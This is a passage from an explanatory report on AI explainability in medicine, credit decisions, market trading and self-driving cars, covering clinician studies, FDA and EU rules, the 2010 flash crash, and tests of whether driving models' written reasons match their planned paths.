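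| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When the model was biased, explanations improved accuracy by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped a little, but they did not make up for the accuracy lost to the model's bias.

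According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations clearly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model. The biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that patients didn't have.

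The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average. They were also the people who decide on treatment, so other specialists might have understood the explanations better. But a later experiment with specialists was no more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the last increase was not significant.

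The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy, but the study was only a survey. In another, researchers randomly gave 118 people one of three kinds of explanation. Those who got counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who got either of the other two kinds, which highlight parts of the image, but the participants were not medical experts.

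Some studies of diagnosis have found that explanations help. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one, but the AI it tested gave only correct advice, so the result doesn't show that explanations help clinicians reject bad advice.

### The dispute over validation

Results like these support an argument that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that a heat map shows where a model found something important but not what it found there. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a lung may assume that the model detected the same shadow they did, when it could have responded to something else there. Ghassemi and colleagues would prefer that developers validate models rigorously on many kinds of patient. They still consider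 explanations useful for checking how a model behaves overall.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works, but they had good evidence that both helped patients. London concludes that medicine should require the same kind of evidence for AI, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of more accurate systems.

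Others think that validation is not enough. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, name informed consent and liability among the legal matters that depend on explanation. Their side of the dispute rests on three claims, which are not equally strong:

- **Catching errors.** Validation shows how often a model is right, but the doctor has to decide about one patient. The evidence above suggests that heat maps rarely help with this. Showing the inputs is more promising, because a doctor can see at once that the agent has missed last year's bleed.
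- **Consent.** Patients need to know the risks and alternatives, and most of that comes from trials of the treatment. But a patient who fears bleeding more than a stroke also needs to know if the agent ranked the treatments by a different priority.
- **Liability.** A doctor who harms a patient may have to defend the decision in court. "The system is right 90% of the time" is a weak defence if the patient's records contained an obvious reason not to follow it.

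London's comparison with drugs also fits some systems better than others. A drug stays the same after its trial, but a developer can update a model, and an agent may gather different information about each patient, so a hospital would have to keep validating these systems. Even so, after her study Jabbour recommended finding biased models before anyone uses them, which puts validation first.

### The Swedish mammography trial

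The best evidence that AI can help patients without giving reasons comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

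Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

The radiologists received very little explanation. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what appeared on their screens:

1. Every examination had a risk score from 1 to 10. Those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest to one.
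2. If the score was 8 or higher, the system could also mark suspicious areas and give each a score from 1 to 98. It hid the marks at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their reading.
3. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The marks showed where to look and how suspicious an area was, but not why it was suspicious. The published procedure includes no written reasons, similar cases or guidelines. Hiding the marks until radiologists had looked for themselves resembles the cognitive forcing described earlier. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the system left marks off lower-risk images because too many marks could distract radiologists or cause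 false alarms.

The trial supports London's position, since the benefit came from a tested procedure and not from reasons. The trial can't show whether the marks helped, because no group had risk scores without marks. The extra cancers found could be due to the risk scores, the marks or the instruction to call back the riskiest 1%. AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, because most images went to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists at a single unit read all the images with one version of the software, so other hospitals would need to check their own results.

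Women learned about the study from their screening invitations and could opt out, and an ethics authority waived written consent. They could refuse AI-supported screening without being told how the AI had assessed their images. That seems reasonable when refusing means ordinary screening and a radiologist still makes the decision, but it would be harder to defend for an agent that chooses a treatment.

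### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, explanations can determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but the law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. FDA guidance, reissued in January 2026, interprets them roughly as follows:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or continuous signals, such as a heart trace.
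- It works with medical information such as records, test results and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The agency recommends that developers meet the last criterion by describing in plain language what information the software needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unusual data, with the most important information first so that the reader isn't overwhelmed.

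For the woman with atrial fibrillation, a good screen would show the guideline and its date, her latest kidney test, and a warning that the agent found no information about previous bleeding. Her doctor, who remembers the bleed, could then override the recommendation.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it explains its alerts well. Software that analyzes mammograms is also a device, because it fails the first criterion. Software that fails a criterion is regulated as a device, not banned.

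In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, an official said that software using a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. Developers may need to test this with users, but the agency had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would be adequate.

The criterion also doesn't establish whether the agent used the stated basis to make its recommendation. If the agent cited a suitable guideline but relied on another patient's kidney test, the citation would hide the error. Listing the actual inputs from the agent's log would give the doctor a chance to spot it.

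### Agents that act without waiting

An agent that changes a dose or orders a scan by itself doesn't give anyone a recommendation to review, so it can't use this exemption for those actions, however clearly it explains them afterwards. If the action is part of diagnosis or treatment, the agent may well be a medical device.

The FDA has not decided how to regulate such agents. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA rates risk on two scales in the paper. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the harm a wrong output could cause. An agent that summarises a leaflet would rank low on both scales, and one that adjusts insulin overnight would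 rank high. The FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation and oversight but proposes no separate rules for them, and the paper is not official guidance.

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* describes a framework whose main approach to testing is modelled on medical training. Developers would test the finished product on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. This is closer to validation than to explanation. It makes sense for an agent that acts without waiting for a doctor's approval, because a doctor who reads its reasons an hour later can't prevent the first mistake. The reasons could still help the doctor reverse the action and prevent a second mistake.

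The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including device makers, objects in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the line between informing people and directing them is unclear. It wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it, and it opposes treating software for patients as automatically riskier. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper argues for caution because patients are less able to recognise errors. That is also a reason not to rely on explanations to protect them.

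### Clinical agents built on language models

These questions still mostly concern future products. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. Researchers have tested such systems, but they have usually checked the decisions more thoroughly than the reasons given for them.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance* (2025), 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, made their decisions, and could then revise them with help from GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for a white male patient and from 63% to 80% for a Black female patient. The study aimed to measure how the advice changed decisions and whether the patient's race and sex affected them, and neither aim requires checking whether the reasons GPT-4 gave were the real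 basis for its advice.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi et al., 2025) describes a system of several agents, tested by Google researchers, that questions patients but may not give them individual medical advice. The system writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a doctor reviews these before the patient receives any advice. In 60 simulated cases, the study's raters judged the system's write-ups and plans to be better than those of clinicians working under the same restriction. This design gives the doctor time to check the write-up. But a write-up can leave out a symptom that the patient mentioned, so the doctor also needs access to the conversation.

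*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. On 304 difficult published cases, a version of the system reached the right diagnosis 85.5% of the time. Experienced doctors averaged 20%, though they had to work without reference tools or colleagues.

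The panel's debate looks like an explanation, and a clinician might find the objections useful, but the study doesn't show whether the debate determined the answer. The researchers scored the system on its diagnoses and the cost of its tests. They could test the debate's effect by rerunning recorded cases without the objector's contribution.

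## Explanations for credit and trading decisions

Someone who is refused a loan usually gets a letter with a few standard phrases, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which lenders call reason codes. In the United States, federal law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and a new EU law lets many consumers ask for an explanation. When prices suddenly collapse in a financial market, though, there may be no single agent whose reasons would explain what happened.

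### From attributions to reason codes

Traditional credit scorecards give points for each fact about an applicant, so a lender can find its reasons by looking at where the applicant lost the most points. With a more complex model, it can rank feature attributions instead. In the earlier example with two inputs, the average applicant's probability of approval was 0.60 and this applicant's was 0.20. Shapley values divided the gap between debt and income, and the lender can match each to a standard phrase:

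| Rank | Input | Attribution | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt | −0.25 | Excessive obligations in relation to income |
| 2 | Income | −0.15 | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested |

The applicant sees only the phrases. They may take the first one as advice to pay off debt, but an attribution doesn't show what would happen if the debt were lower.

The ranking can also change when the model, the applicant and the decision all stay the same:

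| Calculation | Income | Debt | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with the average applicant | −0.15 | −0.25 | Debt |
| The same, with debt entered as two figures | −0.17 | −0.12 each | Income |
| Shapley values, compared with people who only just qualified | −0.25 | −0.05 | Income |
| Leaving out one input at a time, with two debt figures | −0.20 | 0 each | Income |

The second row shows the effect of correlated inputs. Suppose the model receives both total debt and monthly repayments, and either figure alone affects the output as much as both together. Shapley values split the effect between them, so each ranks below income. The lender can avoid this by adding related inputs together before ranking them, but someone has to decide which inputs are related.

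In the third row, the lender has changed the reference group to people who only just qualified, whose average probability is 0.50. Most owe about as much as this applicant but earn more, so income accounts for most of the difference. The official commentary on the US rules allows lenders to compare an applicant either with everyone who applied or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

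The last row uses a different method, which removes one input and measures how much the output changes. Removing either debt figure changes nothing, because the other one is still there. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reports that a regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, ordered a credit bureau to disclose what a person's score would have been without each item of data. In this example, such a disclosure would be accurate but make it look as if debt played no part. Counterfactual search can also give a different answer from Shapley values. In the earlier example, a search that measured changes in euros ranked extra income above less debt.

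### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally gives lenders 30 days after receiving a completed application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* quotes the rule that a statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)".

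The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice briefly explains the decision without justifying it.

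The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, so a lender that can't give them can't lawfully use such a model. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that when lenders use the sample form that many of them copy, they can't just choose the nearest phrase if it doesn't accurately describe the real reason.

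The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents in all. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau doesn't dispute in the notice what the documents said. The act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, but the bureau has withdrawn its explicit statement that complexity is no excuse for failing to give them.

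The CFPB has since weakened other parts of Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October 2026 over the bureau's decision to remove or narrow three protections. The bureau's 2025 proposal concerned policies with discriminatory effects, the discouragement of applicants, and lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It did not concern the duty to give reasons, but the changes make it more important that applicants can recognise discrimination, and reason codes help little with that. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A letter that cites "rental history" may be accurate without showing that rental history stood in for race.

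Applicants have a better chance of finding wrong data. PYMNTS notes that if a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can then dispute errors with the company. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Applicants could then easily spot, for example, that their monthly salary had been entered as their annual salary.

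### The EU's Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive has given EU consumers a credit-specific right to an explanation when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask a human at the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

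Górski points out that this right is easier to invoke than the one in the GDPR. After the SCHUFA ruling, an applicant relying on the GDPR may have to show that the bank "draws strongly" on a score. Under the directive, automated processing only has to be involved, so the applicant keeps the right even if a loan officer makes the final decision. But the directive leaves the meaning of "logic" open. Górski lists possible readings, from a bare notice that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas.

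Górski also argues that Article 18(8) displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't provide the same right. Bauer and colleagues see Article 86 as a residual safeguard that works alongside the GDPR and covers uses of AI that might otherwise escape scrutiny. They don't discuss whether Article 18(8) displaces it, so their view conflicts with his general approach more than with his conclusion about credit scoring.

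The phrase "to the extent" supports a narrower version of Górski's reading. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or business loans to sole traders, so Article 86 could still matter to people applying for those. The dispute matters little for an ordinary consumer loan, because Article 18(8) offers a similar explanation and adds a right to a review.

### A British "right to reasons"

British consumers generally have no right to know why a lender refused them. Sargeant argues in *Mind the Gap* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made their position worse. The act replaced the UK version of Article 22 of the GDPR with rules that reserve the strongest protections for decisions using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Those protections miss discrimination through proxies such as postcodes. The remaining safeguards for automated decisions apply only if there was "no meaningful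 human involvement", which the act leaves largely undefined. A bank could therefore have an employee approve an AI agent's refusals with a click and argue that the safeguards don't apply.

Sargeant proposes a "right to reasons" for every adverse credit decision, whether made by a human or a machine, modelled on the American adverse action notice. She expects it to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain their decisions. The right would also close the loophole for token human involvement. But a British law that copied the American notice would have the same weaknesses, since a lender could still choose the reference group and leave out the figures it used.

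### When the lender chooses the explanation

The choice of explanation method, settings and reference data matters because lenders and refused applicants have opposing interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) distinguishes this situation from one in which engineers use explanations to find and fix faults in their own model. A lender facing a complaint wants an explanation that will withstand it, and can choose all three. There is usually no single correct attribution that an applicant could check the result against.

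Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the aims of transparency laws in such disputes. An outside examiner would need access to the model to check an explanation, and with that access could test the model for discrimination directly. This is a strong argument against using attributions as evidence of fairness, but a weaker one against telling applicants which figures a lender used, because applicants can compare those figures with their own documents.

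Bauer and colleagues describe how a lender could exploit its freedom by picking harmless counterfactuals, the explanation hacking described earlier, or by choosing reference data that make gender seem less influential than it is. Distortions can also arise by accident, and credit-scoring companies have little incentive to correct them because their customers are banks, not applicants.

Their remedy is an independent intermediary that would hold copies of the lender's model and training data. It would give applicants a report combining attributions and counterfactuals. This report would include a warning that the explanation is an approximation, and the likelihood that a change in the applicant's behaviour would change their score. Regulators would get a separate report on the model's overall behaviour and its performance for different groups. The lender's trade secrets would stay with the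 intermediary.

Bauer and colleagues recognise several difficulties. A public agency might be slow or lack expertise, while a private company paid by lenders would have a conflict of interest of its own. The lender would still owe the applicant an explanation under the GDPR, and could face claims if its explanation differed from the intermediary's. An intermediary that handled personal data only on the lender's instructions would not be independent, but one that shared legal responsibility for the data would take on much heavier duties.

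An intermediary would remove the lender's influence over the choice of explanation method, but it would still have to choose one. The intermediary could at least publish a fixed method and reference group before anyone applied. To explain a lending agent's decision, it would also need the documents and messages from the agent's run.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investigators looking into a refused loan can start with the bank that refused it, but those looking into a market crash have no such starting point. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points down on the day. Many of the traders were programs following rules that made sense individually.

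The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the sequence from trading records and interviews with market participants. They published preliminary findings after 12 days and their main report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Futures records identified the accounts behind each trade, but no single database covered orders across all the stock exchanges. The SEC later required the industry to build one.

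The report gives this account:

1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that track the S&P 500 share index.
2. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands, it would try to sell 900, and if 50,000 had, it would try to sell 4,500.
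3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.
4. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the E-mini began to recover. Many automated traders had meanwhile withdrawn from the stock market, and some shares briefly traded for a cent.

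The selling program could have given a perfectly faithful explanation: it was selling 9% of recent volume. A high-frequency program could have reported that it was reducing its holdings. Neither explanation would have covered the crash, because the crash depended on how the programs reacted to each other.

Later accounts disagree about which part of this sequence mattered most. The day after the report came out, CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected that more than half of the fund company's sales took place while prices were rising again. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. That makes it harder to blame the crash on unusual behaviour by these traders, though ordinary trading can still make a fall worse.

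In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which makes other traders expect prices to fall. The authorities alleged that he had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) argues that his orders were unlikely to have caused the crash, and blames the large sale and the state of the market.

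Some of these accounts are compatible. The large sale may have been necessary for the crash even if it would have been harmless on a calmer day. To decide between the others, researchers would have to simulate the afternoon without one of the participants. They would have to guess how each program would have responded, because the trading records don't include the programs that produced the orders.

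### What supervisors ask of firms that use agents

Rules for automated trading emphasize records and controls more than reasons. In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and high-frequency traders must keep time-ordered records of every order, including cancelled ones. Regulators can also ask for a description of a firm's strategies.

US bank supervisors have begun to address agents specifically. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the term that the US government now uses for AI. The framework covers ordinary banking activities, including credit decisions and market activities. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026),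 examiners may consider whether a bank has:

- documented what an agent is for, which data and systems it can use, what actions it can take, and when a human must review or suspend it;
- rated the risk of each use by factors such as the consequences of a mistake, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the agent acts, and how explainable it is;
- decided whether a person must approve each action or only monitor the agent with the power to intervene;
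- monitored rare but harmful events as well as average performance.

The framework is not binding and sets no minimum standard of explanation. It acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain, but banks' legal duties remain the same. A bank whose lending agent refuses an application must still send an accurate adverse action notice.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, will apply its *Guideline E-23* (2025) to insurers as well as banks from 1 May 2027. Institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it for every stage of a model's life, from design to retirement. The guideline covers all kinds of models and, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, doesn't prohibit any of them. It is meant to help institutions manage their risks, so it doesn't give refused applicants a right to an explanation.

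Even good documentation of each agent may not explain what several of them did together. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how much of the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision different systems can supply. Fixed rules can supply all of it, while conventional machine learning can supply very little. With agents, the decision is spread over many steps, the evidence is scattered, and it is unclear who is responsible. The comparison is theoretical, but the refused loan that passes through three companies has all three problems.

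## Explanations for passengers, road users and crash investigators

When a self-driving car moves left to pass a slow lorry, three groups of people may want to know why, at different times. The passenger can hear an explanation during the ride. A motorcyclist in the left lane has about a second to work out what the car will do next. If the car and motorcycle collide, an investigator may spend months establishing what the software detected and which options it rejected.

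| Audience | Time to take it in | What they need | For the lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | A few seconds, perhaps while using a phone | The purpose of the manoeuvre | "Passing a slow lorry" |
| Road user | A second or two | What the car will do next | The indicator and an early, steady movement to the left |
| Investigator | Weeks or months | What the software detected, considered and rejected | The measured gap, the motorcycle's estimated speed, the option of staying behind |

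A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres a second, so people outside it don't have time to read a sentence. Road users rely mostly on its movement, indicators and brake lights. Some companies also use symbols. Waymo's taxis, for example, can display a pedestrian symbol on the roof to show drivers behind why the taxi has stopped. A sign inviting a pedestrian to cross would be riskier, because a car in the next lane might not stop.

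### Explaining a manoeuvre by its purpose

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain driving in their own words. First, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short traffic animations. In one, a car slowed before a blind right turn and then stopped for pedestrians. For each animation, participants described what the car did and explained why it did that instead of something else to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then each rated 13 of these answers for one animation, excluding the descriptions of what the car did.

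Raters slightly preferred answers about purposes or influences to the counterfactual ones. Whichever prompt produced an answer, the best predictor of its rating was how much it seemed to be about the car's goals or intentions. This was also the best predictor of how well an answer helped raters judge when to trust the car, although the choice of prompt made little difference to that. One answer, that the car was obeying traffic law and keeping the pedestrians safe, scored 4.8 out of 5, while another, that it "just followed the directions", scored 2.06. Purposes also appeared in 38% of the plain descriptions. Ratings were no different when the writers believed that a human was driving.

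The comparison is a little unfair to counterfactuals. People gave them in response to a prompt about changing the scene, but raters judged them as explanations of what the car had done. The study also measured opinions, and people can like an explanation that doesn't help them predict anything, as the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment showed. Even so, a preference for purposes makes sense in a car, because a passenger can't change the speed of a lorry the way a refused applicant can reduce their debts. CEMA and similar methods can already supply a purpose, such as saving time.

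### When the car should speak

In a survey reported in *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people expected to trust a self-driving car more if it explained its actions. Experiments have produced less consistent results, partly because the effect depends on the explanation's content and timing.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues with a partly automated car. Some drivers heard only what the car was doing, such as braking, some heard only why, such as an obstacle ahead, and some heard both. Only drivers who heard the reason accepted the car more readily than those who heard no message. Drivers who heard both messages drove most safely, and those who heard only the action drove least safely. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that giving the reason can improve understanding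 and trust more than describing the action alone.

Du and colleagues tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a driving simulator. On one drive the car gave no explanations. On the others it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, within a second afterwards, or beforehand with a request for permission. Participants reported the most trust when the car explained first and then acted by itself. An explanation afterwards was no better than none, and participants thought the car that asked permission was less intelligent. However, the drives had different events, such as a police car approaching on one and a police car parked on the shoulder on another, which may account for some of the differences.

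Hamid and colleagues asked when the car should stay silent. In virtual reality, 41 people aged 19 to 30 rode in a car that announced every event and in one that spoke selectively. The selective car announced an emergency vehicle immediately. It delayed news of a later arrival by 20 seconds, until a break in the passenger's phone task, and didn't mention a mild slowdown while the passenger was watching a video. Participants rated both from 1 to 7:

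| | Announces everything | Speaks selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Passengers found the selective version less useful because it sometimes stayed silent. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the car while passengers were watching the road, the usefulness rating fell from 4.71 to 2.39. Some wrote that without a message they couldn't be sure the car had noticed. A brief acknowledgement might be enough for them. People who already trusted automated cars liked the selective version more. The researchers had scripted when the car would speak, so the study doesn't show that a car could decide this by itself.

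*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation, reports a simulated driving study with 232 people in which errors in the car's explanations lowered ratings of its driving, even though the car drove the same way.

### Models that write a reason with a path

Some driving models now generate written explanations of their actions. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues described an early one in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). They had people watch almost 7,000 driving videos and write what the driver did and why, such as slowing down because the light was turning red. They then trained one neural network to predict the car's speed and steering from video and another to generate the written explanations.

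Each network calculated an attention map, which shows the parts of the image it weighted most heavily. One version penalised differences between the two maps, so that the explanatory sentence would describe what had affected the driving. This connects them only loosely, because two networks can focus on the same traffic light and use it differently. The training sentences were also guesses by people who had watched the videos, not reasons given by the drivers.

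A vision-language-action model combines both jobs in one system. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model by the chip company NVIDIA that works in three steps:

1. A language model processes the camera images and the car's recent movement.
2. It writes a short text linking a decision to its cause, such as moving slightly right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A second network starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into accelerations and curves, which give a path for about the next six seconds.

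According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the second network can draw on everything stored in the matching layer of the language model, including the sentence and the images. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the network could also plan from the images alone.

NVIDIA tried to strengthen the connection by rewarding consistency. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing down or steering left, and compares them with the sentence. The model earns 1 point if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA tested this on a small version of the model, with another AI model grading the reasons from 0 to 5:

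| Training | Quality of reasons | Consistency with path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| With rewards for good reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons made them a worse guide to what the car would do. The grades alone would not have revealed this. Even the score of 0.85 measures only agreement, and a sentence and a path can agree because both depend on the same images, without the sentence influencing the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, therefore calls for tests that intervene on possible causes.

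### Changing the sentence to see if the path moves

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran tests of this kind on four models. They left the images alone, edited the model's sentence and measured how far the path moved. Since even harmless rewording can shift a path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

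effect = distance(edited path, original path) − distance(paraphrased path, original path)

For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives the average effect of two edits as a share of that movement, for the three models tested on the same set of recorded drives:

| Model | Sentence deleted | Decision in the sentence changed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% |
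| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% |

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's sentence changed the planned path no more than rewording it did, so the model seems able to plan without it. A false sentence did change the path, but much less than blanking out the cameras did. This doesn't necessarily make the driving worse, since a car is safer if it ignores a sentence its cameras contradict, but a sentence with so little influence is weak evidence of why the car acted.

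Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited sentences. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it was going left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what would be expected by chance. The measure may exaggerate the problem, because some sentences describe small movements within a lane, which a bend in the road could outweigh. AutoVLA's sentences matched its paths in 187 of 202 scenes on another dataset. But it also receives driving instructions, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the sentence and the path without either affecting the other.

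In a third test, the researchers edited the images to remove the object that a sentence had named. The new sentences no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths didn't always match them.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing written reasoning barely affected the planning scores of the driving models trained for the study, while removing data on the car's movement and route lowered them sharply. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models could distinguish between a green light that lets the car proceed, a pedestrian who would matter only after stepping out, and a parked car that doesn't matter. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan more accurate paths.

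NVIDIA's *LLM Info* dates the release of the current model, Alpamayo 2 Super, to August 2026. NVIDIA offers it mainly as a development tool and as a teacher for smaller models that run in cars. The model can output its intended manoeuvre as well as a path and a reason, and NVIDIA suggests checking whether the manoeuvre and path match. NVIDIA's published results for the model don't include a score for how often the reason and path match.

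A carmaker could run such a check before playing a sentence to passengers. The check would stop the car from announcing a move to the right while moving left, but it would not detect a false cause, such as a lorry being given as the reason when the car was avoiding a cyclist.

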